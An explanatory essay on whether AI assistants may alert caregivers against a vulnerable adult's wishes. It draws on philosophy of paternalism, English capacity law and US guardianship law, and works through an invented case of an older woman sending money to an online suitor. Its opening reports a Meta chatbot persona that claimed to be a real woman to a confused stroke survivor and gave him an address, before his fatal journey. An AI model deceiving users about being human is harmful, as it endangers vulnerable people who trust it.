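# Should AI assistants ever involve caregivers against a vulnerable adult's wishes?

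## What would it mean for an AI assistant to involve a caregiver?

Many people with dementia, a brain injury, an intellectual disability or a serious mental illness rely on others for part of their daily lives. Some of them now also talk every day with an AI assistant, which here means a chatbot, voice device or software agent, along with any monitoring by the company behind it. A person may tell the assistant about a danger their relatives don't know about, and may not want them to find out. Whether the assistant or its operator may tell someone anyway is a question for ethics, law and product design. Doctors, social workers and bank staff have faced versions of it for decades. Unlike them, an assistant runs at all hours, keeps a record of what the person types, and belongs to a company that has usually never met anyone in the household.

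A death in New Jersey in March 2025 shows how much can depend on what a family does not know. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed it for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the family's account and the chat transcript. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef, had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to work in a kitchen. By early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had got lost walking in his neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the earliest appointment was three months away, and Horwitz reports no diagnosis.

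On Facebook Messenger, Wongbandue had exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. In the transcript, which is about a thousand words long, he conveyed that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot's replies turned romantic. When he asked if it was real, it assured him that he was talking to a real woman, and it gave him a New York address and a door code. A notice that the messages were AI-generated appeared at the top of the chat, but the first few texts pushed it off the screen.

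On 25 March he packed a bag to visit this friend and brushed off Linda's questions about who it was. She suspected someone meant to rob him. She put their daughter on the phone to him, took him on an errand to the hardware store and then hid his phone. Early in the evening their son called the police. The officers told Linda they could not stop him from leaving, but they persuaded him to carry an Apple AirTag tracking device in his jacket. He set off at 8:45 p.m., fell near a Rutgers University parking lot on his way to the train, and died on 28 March after three days on life support. The family did not find the chats until the day after the fall.

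The case is an obviously flawed model for alerts because Meta's chatbot was itself the danger. If it had not posed as a woman, there would have been nothing to report. His daughter, Julie, told Horwitz that he probably would not have believed anyone was waiting for him if the chatbot had not written "I am real." Horwitz also does not describe him asking the chatbot to keep a secret. But three relatives spent the day trying to stop him from making a trip that made no sense to them, while the explanation was in a message thread on Meta's service. If Linda had seen it that morning, she might have talked him out of going, though he might have gone anyway.

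### Ruth

In this invented case, the possible harm comes from someone other than the assistant. Ruth is 78 and lives alone. She has mild dementia, meaning her memory and reasoning have declined enough to interfere with daily life, though she still does most things for herself. She talks every day with an AI assistant that reminds her of appointments and helps with her letters. Some months ago she met a man online, and she is now sending him money. She has told the assistant about this and told it not to tell her daughter, who visits on Sundays and helps with the shopping.

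Nobody has established that the man is a fraud or assessed whether Ruth can still make decisions about sums of this size. Ruth also hasn't said why she wants to keep her daughter out of it. She may find the romance embarrassing or fear losing control of her bank account, or the man may have told her to keep quiet.

Most of this is realistic. *Perceptions of the Role of Living Alone in Providing Services to Patients* estimates that 4.3 million Americans aged 55 and over live alone with some degree of cognitive impairment, a quarter of all older adults who have it. *Characteristics, Needs, and Perspectives of Individuals Living Alone With Dementia*, a review of research, lists financial exploitation among the dangers they face, along with falls and medication errors, and notes that nobody else is in the home to see how they manage. As for the man, people aged 60 and over reported losing $584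 million to confidence and romance scams in 2025, according to FBI figures published by HousingWire. The FBI total for all ages was $929 million. The FTC (2025), the US consumer regulator, attributes a fourfold rise in older adults' reported fraud losses between 2020 and 2024 largely to losses above $100,000, including some from romance scams. These figures are based on complaints and cover everyone over 60, most of whom don't have dementia.

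### Five different acts

"Involving a caregiver" can refer to any of five things the assistant might do.

1. It can urge Ruth to tell someone herself, whether her daughter, a friend or her bank. Nothing leaves the conversation unless she takes it out.
2. It can answer a caregiver's question. Ruth's daughter, using the assistant on a Sunday, asks whether her mother has been sending money to anyone.
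3. It can alert a contact Ruth chose, meaning someone she named for this purpose and whose involvement she does not now oppose. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is built around such a person.
4. It can alert someone over her objection.
5. It can block what she does, for instance by refusing to make the transfer or by holding it back for two days.

In the third and fourth of these, an alert is a message about Ruth that the assistant or its operator sends to someone else without being asked.

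Designers easily treat these acts as one. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, drew storyboards of a household "bot" helping older people and discussed them with 16 healthy older adults and nine pairs, each made up of an older adult with memory problems and a family caregiver. In one storyboard, Felix, who has memory impairment and has wandered off before, walks towards his front door while his wife, Veronica, is out shopping. The bot locks the door and messages Veronica. The scene combines an alert with a block, but a reason for one is not automatically a reason for the other. The bot could message Veronica and leave the door unlocked, in which case she would have to hurry home. It could also lock the door without messaging anyone, which would leave Felix shut in without anybody knowing.

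Other scenes in the set each involve only one act. In one, an agent tells an older woman, and nobody else, that she has lately been giving her niece an unusual amount of money. In another, an agent refuses to answer relatives' questions about someone in decline. In a third, an agent reports a person's overspending to their spouse. The scene with Pat, who has memory impairment, is harder to classify. She is driving with her son when he brings up the time she stopped at a green light. She calls it a one-off, and the bot interrupts to list two more incidents from the previous week. This is an alert, because nobody asked the bot, but Pat is there to dispute what it says, a chance Ruth would not have if a message went to her daughter's phone.

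The five acts can't be ranked simply from mild to severe, because they take different things from Ruth. An alert leaves her free to send the money but takes away her say over who knows about it, whereas a blocked transfer stops her from sending it but reveals nothing to her daughter. Ruth might well prefer the block if she dreads her daughter's reaction most. One act can also lead to the effects of another. For example, a daughter who receives an alert may take away Ruth's bank card, in which case the assistant has indirectly caused a block.

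An assistant can urge Ruth gently or forcefully. Suggesting once that she talk to someone she trusts leaves her as free to decide as before. Repeating the suggestion twenty times a day puts pressure on her. Saying "tell her by Friday or she will get a message" amounts to alerting the caregiver, with advance notice to Ruth.

When the daughter asks her question on Sunday, the assistant could disclose the payments, decline to discuss them, or deny that there are any. Declining protects Ruth only if the assistant routinely declines such questions. If it talks freely about her appointments but won't discuss money, the daughter can infer the answer. A denial would keep the secret better, but the assistant would be lying to someone who is trying to help. Drawing on earlier research on families, Chang and colleagues note that a conversational agent has to handle questions of whom it is accountable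 to, whether it keeps secrets and whether it takes sides.

### Against which wishes?

An alert can go against Ruth's wishes in three ways.

A vulnerable adult may have expressed no view about alerts to a caregiver because nobody asked her. The company may have switched on the safety feature itself, or mentioned it in terms of service that she did not read. Anyone who says that an alert would go against her wishes is then guessing, perhaps from how private she has always been. A guess about her wishes could be wrong in either direction, and asking her would often settle the question.

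Even in the basic version of Ruth's case, where she refuses now, it matters exactly what she has refused. "Don't tell my daughter" does not obviously cover her bank, her doctor or an old friend. It may not even mean that her daughter should be told nothing. Ruth might mind very much if her daughter heard about the romance, but much less if she heard only about some odd payments. An assistant can ask Ruth which she means.

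Or she may have agreed earlier but refuse now. Suppose that just after her diagnosis Ruth asked the assistant to contact her daughter if she ever began sending money to a stranger. Now she has begun to, but she says the man is not a stranger and cancels the arrangement. Whichever request the assistant follows, it overrides the other. She may have foreseen this situation when she made the first request, but she may also have simply changed her mind.

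### Who makes the decision

Either software or a person may trigger a message to Ruth's daughter. The language model that Ruth talks with may have a tool for contacting people and use it during a conversation. A classifier, a separate program that scores text for signs of a particular danger, may set off an alert whenever the score passes a threshold the company has set. Or a human reviewer, an employee or contractor, may read what the software has flagged and decide whether to contact her daughter. A company can also combine these methods, so that the classifier flags a conversation, the reviewer confirms the flag, and the model tells Ruth what is about to happen.

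Ruth can argue with the model, which has the conversation to go on, but so can the man if he is dictating what she types. She cannot explain anything to a classifier. A reviewer may notice what software missed, for example that the "stranger" is a nephew. But the reviewer, whom she has never met, reads her private messages before anyone has decided whether her daughter should hear of them. Ruth asked for secrecy, so for her that reading is already a disclosure. In each arrangement, people at the company chose the tool, the threshold or the reviewers' instructions, and they remain responsible.

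### Capacity, caregivers and confidentiality

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Ruth may be able to decide whom to have lunch with but unable to weigh up a request for $5,000 from someone she has never met. She may follow the matter well in the morning and lose track of it by evening. A diagnosis of mild dementia doesn't determine whether she has capacity, and neither does a foolish choice, since people without dementia also send money to swindlers. Clinicians and courts have tests for capacity, but nobody has applied them to Ruth. She also has two decisions to make, what to do about the money and who should hear about it, and she could have capacity for either without the other.

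A caregiver is a relative, friend or paid worker who helps a person with daily life. A guardian is someone to whom a court has given authority to make some or all decisions for an adult, though some places use another title, such as conservator or deputy. Ruth's daughter is a caregiver. No court has appointed her as guardian, and Ruth has not signed a power of attorney, the document by which an adult gives someone else authority to act for them. The daughter has a key to the house, but being a daughter does not by itself entitle her to run her mother's finances or read her messages. Many people in Ruth's position have less help than she does. *Living alone with dementia is a neglected source of inequality* (Clare, Martyr and colleagues, 2025) cites a British study in which 18% of the participants who lived alone with dementia had little or no support. An assistant helping someone in that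 group may have no caregiver to alert.

Confidentiality is the obligation not to share what another person has disclosed in trust. Doctors and therapists owe it to their patients under professional rules and law. How far an AI company owes Ruth something similar is part of the dispute, but she has said she expects it. Members of a family can also have separate confidences. *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models* gives two examples: a person with dementia may want to limit what their adult children can see, and a caregiver may want to hide their own exhaustion from a doctor. Treating the family as a single user with one set of secrets would fail both of them. Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in dementia care*, describe the same split over monitoring, which relatives and clinicians may welcome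 as safety and the person with dementia may experience as surveillance.

A vulnerable adult is one whose condition or circumstances make it harder to protect their own interests. Ruth is vulnerable because she is alone most of the week, her memory is unreliable, and a man who may be a professional liar has her attention. This doesn't show that she lacks capacity, which is the ability to make a given decision. All the older adults with memory problems in the study by Chang and colleagues were well enough to give their own consent to take part. Wongbandue was vulnerable by any standard on the evening he left home, and Linda believed that his brain "was not processing information the right way". But Horwitz mentions no assessment of his capacity to decide on a train journey, and the police treated him as free to go.

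## When should a person's refusal settle the matter?

Ruth has told her assistant not to tell her daughter. On one view that settles the matter, because the money and the secret are both hers. Liberal philosophers have defended this view for more than 150 years and have also tried to say when it stops applying.

### The argument against paternalism

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version in *On Liberty* (1859). Society may use force on an adult to prevent harm to others, he argued, but the adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg worked the argument out in more detail in *Harm to Self* (1986). Combined and applied to Ruth, it goes like this:

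1. Adults have authority over matters that mainly concern themselves.
2. This authority covers bad choices as well as good ones.
3. So when an adult's choice about such a matter is informed and voluntary, other people may not override it just for that adult's own good.
4. The payments, and the question of who hears about them, mainly concern Ruth.
5. Her choices about both are informed and voluntary.
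6. So other people may not override them just for her own good.

Mill and Feinberg give different reasons for respecting Ruth's authority. Mill argued partly that people usually know their own circumstances better, and care more about their own lives, than any outsider does. That reason is weak here, since an assistant that has processed thousands of descriptions of romance scams may well recognise one sooner than Ruth would. Feinberg compared a person's authority over their life to a state's sovereignty over its territory. A country doesn't lose its independence because a neighbour would govern it better, and on this account Ruth keeps her authority even if the assistant is much better at spotting fraud.

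Sarah Conly (2013) rejects the conclusion in *Against Autonomy*. She argues that people reason badly in predictable ways, and that stopping them from acting on that reasoning can serve goals they already have. Ruth presumably wants enough money to live on. But she may want the man's company more, and anyone who ranks those goals for her is doing more than correcting her reasoning.

It is also debatable whether all this mainly concerns Ruth. If she sends away her rent money, her daughter may end up supporting her, and Mill accepted that society can step in when people harm themselves in a way that breaches a duty to someone else. But nothing in Ruth's case so far suggests such a breach, and if a relative's worry were enough to justify interference, hardly any choice would be safe from it. An alert is also milder than the force Mill had in mind, but the argument still applies. A doctor who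 phones a patient's mother about the patient's drinking has made a decision that belonged to the patient, even without forcing him to do anything, and an assistant that alerts a caregiver against someone's wishes does the same.

The weakest step is the claim that Ruth's choices are informed and voluntary. The argument rules out hard paternalism, which means interfering with an informed and voluntary choice for the person's own good. Soft paternalism means interfering only when a choice is not adequately informed or voluntary, or to find out whether it is. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism but doubted that it was paternalism at all, since it protects people from things they haven't really chosen.

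### Mill's unsafe bridge

Mill imagined an officer who sees a man about to step onto a bridge that the officer knows is unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill thought the officer may seize the man and turn him back, and that this hardly infringes his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Feinberg allowed brief interference in such cases to find out whether the person knows what they are doing. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist has to let him cross.

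Mill wrote that when harm is possible but not certain, only the person at risk can judge whether the risk is worth taking, so others should warn him and not restrain him. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

Ruth's case is closer to the restricted version. Nobody knows whether the man is a fraud, and the assistant talks to her every day, so there is time to warn her. On Mill's terms, it should tell her plainly that he may be one. Her dementia, or the romance itself, might bring her under his exception, but someone would have to find out whether it does.

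Stopping the man on the bridge also differs from alerting a caregiver, because an alert can't be taken back. The man loses only a minute if he already knew the danger, but if the assistant messages Ruth's daughter and Ruth turns out to have known exactly what she was doing, the daughter still knows about the romance. Holding a payment for two days while someone asks Ruth about it is much closer to Mill's example, because the payment can go through later. So Mill's example is a good argument for questions, warnings and short delays, but a poor one for telling the person Ruth wanted kept out of it, at least while there are less revealing ways to check.

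### The capacity test in England and Wales

Anyone who stops Ruth to check whether she can make this choice needs a test for it. Countries and US states use different tests. The one in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, is useful because it breaks the question into steps.

Under section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people dealing with Ruth must assume that she has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before they treat her as unable to, and they may not treat her as unable merely because her decision is unwise. Under section 2, she lacks capacity only if her inability to decide results from a temporary or permanent impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Her age or diagnosis alone cannot establish that she lacks capacity, which must be proved on the balance of probabilities.

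Practicable help with the decision about payments might mean explaining how romance scams work, in short sentences, at the time of day when Ruth is most alert, with a written list of what she has already sent. Help with the decision to keep the payments secret might mean asking what she is afraid her daughter will do, and pointing out that she could talk to a friend or her bank instead. Sending $5,000 to a man she has never met is probably unwise, and so is hiding it from a daughter who could help, but under section 1 neither decision is enough to show that she lacks capacity.

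Section 3 lists four abilities. A person who lacks any one of them, even after help, is unable to make the decision.

| Ability | Sending the money | Keeping it from her daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the relevant information | She has never met the man, he may be lying, and she may never get the money back. | Her daughter could help her check on him, but might also try to take over her finances. |
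| Retain it | She remembers what she has already sent for long enough to decide about the next payment. | She remembers what she is hiding, and why, for long enough to decide. |
| Use or weigh it | She can set the risk of fraud against what he means to her and what she needs to live on. | She can set embarrassment or loss of control against the chance of help. |
| Communicate the decision | She can say, type or signal what she wants to do. | She can say, type or signal whom she wants to keep out of it. |

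The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test, meaning that it looks at how the person makes the decision. Under section 3, someone who retains the relevant information only briefly can still have capacity, so if Ruth understands everything at ten in the morning and has forgotten it by four, her decision at ten may still be valid. But the relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each option. If she believes every payment is the first, she can't weigh the next one properly, however well she reasons.

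Whether someone can use or weigh information is harder to judge, especially when they are in love. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* argues that conscious deliberation is less central to competence than people often suppose. A choice driven by emotion can be competent, and it matters more whether the person can correct it when it conflicts with their own priorities. Suppose Ruth learns that the man's photograph is of somebody else. If she stops paying, she is using that ability. If she agrees that it looks bad but sends another $500 an hour later, with no idea how the two fit together, there is more reason to doubt her competence, though plenty of people without dementia have done the same.

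Ruth might lose track of the sums but still explain clearly that her daughter took away her car keys last year and that she doesn't want to lose her bank card too. There might then be grounds to stop a payment, but not to tell her daughter about it against her wishes. Or Ruth might understand the payments but believe, because of her illness, that her daughter is an impostor. Her refusal to involve her daughter would then carry less weight, even though the payments would still be hers to decide on. The two decisions are not fully separate, because Ruth has to understand the danger of the payments when she decides to keep them secret.

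If she lacked capacity for either decision, the Act would require anyone acting for her to do so in her best interests, a standard that still gives weight to her wishes. Some disability-rights advocates object to using capacity tests at all.

### The test in 2026

The four abilities were still the law in August 2026. The official Code of Practice on applying them dates from 2007, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* notes that the government has never revised it. The government consulted on a draft in 2022 but took it no further.

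Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026) describes *TDB v London Borough of Haringey*, a Court of Appeal case about a council that assessed a man's care needs without assessing his capacity. The first judge had seen no cause for concern and thought the council could rely on the presumption that he had capacity. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Baker held that whenever there is reason to doubt the capacity of someone in that position, a qualified professional must assess it before the council completes its work.

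The ruling is about councils, but its reasoning also applies to Ruth's case. An operator that sees Ruth repeatedly forget what she has sent can't use the presumption of capacity as an excuse to ignore her forgetting. It also can't treat doubt about her capacity as a finding that she lacks it. That doubt is a reason to assess her capacity properly, much as the officer at the bridge holds the man to ask him a question.

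A Supreme Court decision of June 2026 bears on what happens if a person fails the test. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026), the court held that people who lack legal capacity to decide where they live may still validly consent to their confinement, for the purposes of the human right to liberty. They must have a basic understanding of their situation and show that they accept it, and nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources* (2026), written by one of the Attorney General's barristers in the case, reports very strongly divided opinions about the decision. Accepting confinement is very different from refusing an alert, but the judgment shows that the views of someone without capacity can still have legal effect.

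### Should the required level of capacity rise with the risk?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that the threshold for decision-making capacity should rise with the risk of the decision. On their view, Ruth needs only modest abilities to decide on a $20 gift, more to decide on $5,000, and still more to sign away her house. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 works that took a position on this question. Twenty-two supported a threshold that varies with risk, and the review counts Feinberg among the supporters.

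The main argument is that an assessor may either let someone without capacity come to harm or overrule someone who has it. As the possible harm grows, the first mistake becomes worse relative to the second, so the assessor should demand more before accepting the person's choice. Supporters add that people already judge competence this way in ordinary life, and that a single high bar for every decision would take trivial decisions away from people. English judges have said similar things. In *Re T*, an older case about refusing medical treatment, the court held that a more serious decision requires greater capacity. Section 3 of the 2005 Act contains no such scale, although a serious decision may involve more consequences to understand.

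Mark Wicclair objected, as did Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, that this allows paternalism by redefining capacity. A company that thinks Ruth's payments are a disaster could raise the standard of capacity for large payments until she fails it, record that she lacked capacity and message her daughter. It could then truthfully claim never to have overruled a competent customer, but only because it counts people as incompetent when it most wants to overrule them. Culver and Gert would ask separately whether Ruth is able to decide and whether her decision should stand. A company that wanted to override her would then have to defend doing so openly.

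Eleven of the works in the review also raise an asymmetry problem. If the standard for competence depends on the risk of the particular answer, a patient may be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Likewise, Ruth might be competent to let the assistant tell her daughter but not to refuse, so the assistant would be asking for her permission but accepting only a yes.

Brock replied that the charge of confusing two questions assumes that capacity is purely a matter of ability. He and Buchanan use the word to mean a judgement about who should decide, which obviously has to take risk into account. He also denied that their view makes respect for competent choices empty, because it requires a finding about the patient's abilities as well as a belief that overruling the patient is justified. Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry between consenting and refusing, and Brock adds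 that the two can involve different reasoning. Govert den Hartogh argues, more appealingly, that a refusal may give someone a reason to look into the patient's competence when consent would not, but that whatever they find applies to consent and refusal alike.

Part of this dispute is about how to use a word. Berens and Kim found that all 12 works that treat ability and authority as a single judgement favour the variable threshold, while none of the seven that separate them do. But the wording matters when the same company sets the threshold and sends the alert, because Culver and Gert's version makes it harder for the company to hide what it is doing.

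Wicclair would instead keep the test the same and vary the evidence required. Ruth needs the same abilities for $20 and for $5,000, but an assessor should check more carefully before accepting that she has them for the larger sum. Twelve of the works support only this version, and none of the critics of variable thresholds attack it. Ian Wilks doubts that the two approaches differ in practice, and he has a point, because some doubt may remain after any amount of checking, and someone has to decide who gets the benefit of it. Under the Mental Capacity Act, Ruth does, because she is presumed to have capacity unless the evidence makes it more likely than not that she lacks it. With that rule in place, Wicclair's version seems better suited to an assistant. Ruth would face more questions about a large payment, which she can answer, but not a standard that the company had raised to get the result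 it wanted.

### Choices made under pressure or deception

Ruth could have all four abilities and still not be choosing freely if someone is bullying or conning her. The Act doesn't cover people whose only difficulty is what someone else is doing to them, because that isn't an impairment of the mind or brain. In England and Wales, the High Court can sometimes protect them under its inherent jurisdiction, a power that judges developed without relying on a statute.

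The leading case is *DL v A Local Authority* (2012). DL, a man in his fifties, lived with his parents, who were 90 and 85. According to *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012), a summary by the London barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, the court assumed that he was aggressive towards his parents, controlled whom they saw, tried to make his father sign over the house and pressed both of them to have his mother moved into a care home against her wishes. DL disputed most of this. The Court of Appeal held that the High Court could protect the parents even if they had capacity under the Act. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Inherent Jurisdiction Note* (2016) explains that this power covers adults who are under constraint, coercion or undue influence, or who for some other reason cannot choose freely or give genuine consent.

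*Re X* (2026), described in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Protecting autonomy* (2026), looks very much like Mill's bridge. Devon and Cornwall Police learned that a woman was about to fly abroad to her husband, who they feared would kill her. She had capacity and insisted that she was going freely. But she had earlier given detailed accounts of abuse, which she never withdrew, and the police believed that threats and family pressure had overcome her will. They telephoned a judge to ask for a short travel ban to give her "some breathing space". According to a police officer's later statement, she then engaged with the police and support agencies and accepted that the journey would probably have ended in her death. Mr Justice Hayden wrote that the aim was to restore her ability to make her own choices.

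In *Re X*, the police had strong evidence and had to persuade a judge, a life was under threat, and X had a lawyer at the next hearing. An AI company watching Ruth's messages would have none of these unless it went looking for them. The courts also haven't settled how far the power should go. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) interprets a Supreme Court ruling on adoption to mean that the jurisdiction still exists and that the open question is how judges should use it.

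Telling the family was not the remedy in either case. In *DL* the son was the alleged abuser, and in *Re X* relatives were part of the pressure. A system that responded to signs of coercion by alerting the nearest caregiver could have alerted the son in *DL*. If the man online has told Ruth to keep quiet, her secrecy may be his idea, and the assistant can ask her whose idea it was. A worrying answer is a reason to get her help from somebody independent, but it doesn't settle whether that person should be her daughter.

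Ruth's more likely problem is deception. If the man is a fraud, she is like the traveller who doesn't know about the bridge. She wants to help someone who loves her, and he doesn't. The assistant can tell her this may be happening, but she may not believe it, especially if he has warned her that people will try to come between them. A determined soft paternalist could then keep insisting that she is still uninformed until she gives in. This would repeat the tactic Wicclair complained about, with "informed" in place of "competent".

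The assistant can avoid that by tying any delay to a particular check, with an end date. It might suggest a live video call before the next payment, or offer to search for the man's photograph elsewhere online. If the checks turn up nothing and Ruth still wants to pay, she is knowingly taking a risk. If the search finds the same face under three other names and she pays anyway, there is now doubt about whether she can weigh what she has learned, and that needs a proper assessment.

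### What can an assistant learn about capacity from conversation?

Language models can do part of this work when experts prepare the material. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) studied 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment, almost half of them with dementia. Specialists turned each file into a short anonymous case description, and ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended a legal outcome. The models agreed with the medical board in 79.5% to 86.3% of cases. These rates are less impressive given that a program that always recommended full guardianship on grounds of mental disorder would have agreed with the board in 65.8% of cases.

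The models did well where the board recommended full guardianship or none at all, but badly in between. Turkish law lets people who can't manage because of age, disability or illness request a guardian themselves. The models were right in only 22% to 30% of the 27 cases the board put in this category, and usually recommended full guardianship instead. The test was partly unfair, since the descriptions didn't record whether the person had made a request. But ChatGPT and Claude also identified only three of the 18 cases in which the board recommended a legal adviser, a lighter measure, while Gemini identified 14. Someone with mild dementia may well fall in this middle range, where the models' typical mistake was to restrict people too much.

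Newer models may well score higher, but Ruth's assistant would still have only what she types, while the case descriptions in the study included findings from neurologists, psychiatrists and forensic doctors. The study was also about guardianship in general, whereas whether Ruth's refusal settles the matter depends on her ability to make two particular decisions.

Text alone can still give some evidence of capacity. In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric inpatients*, two interviewers saw the same 55 patients one to seven days apart and reached excellent agreement about who had capacity. Senior clinicians also judged capacity from transcripts of the interviews. But the interviewers used a structured tool designed to show whether a patient understood and could reason about treatment, and chats about appointments and letters aren't designed for that. An assistant could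 learn more by asking Ruth to explain in her own words who the man is, how much she has sent and what she would do if it never came back. "Yes, I understand" is weak evidence, particularly if the assistant has just supplied the explanation she is agreeing with.

An assistant may have months of conversation with Ruth to compare, while a doctor may see her for only half an hour. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making* treats the fit between patients' underlying values and their current preferences as a useful part of an assessment. The assistant could notice that Ruth has always been careful with money, or that she has given generously to near-strangers all her life. It could also notice that she forgot a payment she made yesterday, or that she follows things better in the mornings. None of this proves anything without further inquiry, since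 people change in their seventies and a sudden decline may come from a treatable infection. The assistant also can't tell from text who else is in the room, and it can't always tell whether Ruth is the one typing.

We shouldn't rely on an assistant to know when a decision is beyond its competence. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with 35 physicians and psychologists on decisions about who should get support. In both groups, ratings of how well a patient functioned were not significantly associated with the decision about support. The models reported more intellectual humility than the experts did, but this humility was unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. The study didn't test capacity, and seven models is a small sample. Still,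 an assistant's admission that it might be wrong about Ruth doesn't make its judgment more reliable.

An assistant that does check Ruth's capacity should tell her. Slipping test questions into a chat about her letters would be examining her without her consent, and if she noticed, she might stop mentioning the man.

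## What should guide others when the person cannot decide?

Suppose a professional assesses Ruth and finds that, even with help, she can't make the decision about the payments. Someone else then has to make it. If she also can't decide who should know about the payments, her refusal no longer settles whether her daughter hears about the man, but her lack of capacity doesn't by itself mean her daughter should be told. Whoever decides for Ruth needs the authority to do so and a standard to decide by.

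### What a guardian takes over

In the United States, a court can give someone that authority by appointing a guardian. According to the Department of Justice's *Guardianship*, someone must first petition the court, alleging that an adult is incapacitated. In most states anyone may do this, though petitioners are often relatives, friends, health care providers or government agencies. The court may appoint a lawyer for the adult and send an investigator. After a hearing, it can grant the petition, narrow it or dismiss it. The adult has the right to receive notice, have a lawyer, cross-examine witnesses and appeal. Petitioners typically must prove the need for a guardian by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the balance of probabilities in the Mental Capacity Act.

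An adult under guardianship can lose the right to choose where to live, consent to medical treatment, manage or sell property, make contracts, drive, marry and vote. The recent trend is towards limited guardianship, in which the court removes only the rights that the adult can't exercise. But the Autistic Self Advocacy Network claims in *Ending Guardianship*, a campaigning document, that most guardianships are full, meaning the guardian makes every decision. AARP, the membership organisation for older Americans, cites a 2018 estimate of 1.3 million adult guardianships in the United States, though legal experts say the exact figure is hard to determine.

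The Department of Justice's *Guardianship Overview* recommends guardianship only when there is no other reasonable way to meet someone's needs. Ruth might avoid it by signing a power of attorney while she still has capacity. The department also calls guardianship a "double-edged sword" in connection with elder abuse. A guardian could quickly stop the payments to the man but would then control the same money, and a dishonest guardian could take it.

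If the assistant alerts Ruth's daughter, the daughter may petition for guardianship. Ruth could dispute the evidence in court before losing the right to manage her money, but she gets no such chance before the alert. An alert takes far less from her than guardianship does, so it doesn't need the same safeguards. Still, the company should consider that its alert could lead to a petition. A court can restore rights later, for instance if the person improves or finds better support, but someone has to ask.

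### The best-interests checklist

In England and Wales, a court can appoint a deputy, but relatives and professionals also make many decisions for people who lack capacity without any court appointment. They must act in the person's best interests. Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out how to work out what those are. The person deciding must:

1. not rely merely on someone's age or appearance, or on a condition or behaviour that might lead others to unjustified assumptions;
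2. consider all the relevant circumstances they know about;
3. consider whether the person is likely to have capacity later, and when;
4. let the person take part in the decision as fully as possible, and encourage them to;
5. not be motivated by a desire to bring about the person's death, if the decision is about life-sustaining treatment;
6. consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything they wrote while they had capacity, along with the beliefs, values and other factors that would probably influence them;
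7. take into account the views of anyone the person named for this purpose, their carers and others interested in their welfare, and any attorney or deputy, where it is practicable and appropriate to consult them.

Parliament wrote this list for people such as carers, doctors and attorneys, and it may not bind a software company. But its questions are worth asking before telling Ruth's daughter. The third could change what happens. If Ruth understands the matter better in the mornings, an operator that notices a problem at four in the afternoon can often wait until ten the next day and ask her again.

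The official notes on section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* describe best interests as an objective test, not a test of what the person would have wanted. They state that no factor on the list has priority over another, but also that well-considered written statements are likely to carry particular weight. These remarks are compatible if they mean that the law has no fixed ranking but a careful note from Ruth could still matter a great deal in her case.

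The last item on the list is a duty to seek the daughter's views about what would be best for Ruth, but only where that is appropriate. Consulting her seems reasonable because she helps with the shopping and obviously cares about her mother's welfare. But when the decision is whether to tell her about the man, consulting her about it reveals the secret. An operator could ask a vaguer question, such as whether Ruth has ever said whom she would want to help with her money, but most daughters who got that question from an AI company would call their mother almost immediately.

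Under section 1 of the Act, anyone acting for Ruth must also consider whether they could achieve the same purpose in a way that restricts her rights and freedom less. If the purpose is to stop her from losing her savings, her bank may achieve it by holding the payments, without her daughter learning anything.

### Deciding as the person would have decided

Under substituted judgment, the person deciding tries to make the choice the adult would have made if able. Agnieszka Jaworska's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the reasoning. If we ought to respect people's choices while they can make them, we can keep respecting those people afterwards by working out what they would have chosen. Bioethicists usually rank an advance directive first, meaning instructions the person left for a time when they couldn't decide. Substituted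 judgment comes next, and best interests is used only if too little is known about the person's wishes and values.

That order has no step for asking the person what they want now. National Guardianship Association guidance, as summarised by the Department of Justice, says a guardian should first ask the adult to choose and help them express the choice. The guardian should try to reconstruct what the adult would have wanted only if that fails. Someone with mild dementia can usually say a good deal about what she wants, even about a matter she can't decide alone, so the guardians' order is better for Ruth.

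The Washington State Legislature's *Duties of guardian for adult* writes substituted judgment into law. A guardian must make the decision they reasonably believe the adult would make if able, unless it would "unreasonably harm or endanger" the adult's welfare or personal or financial interests. In that case, or if the guardian can't work out what the adult would decide, the guardian acts in the adult's best interests. Guardians may not substitute their own moral or religious values. So a guardian who disapproves of a 78-year-old woman having an online romance could not end it for that reason, but could stop payments that would leave her unable to pay the rent.

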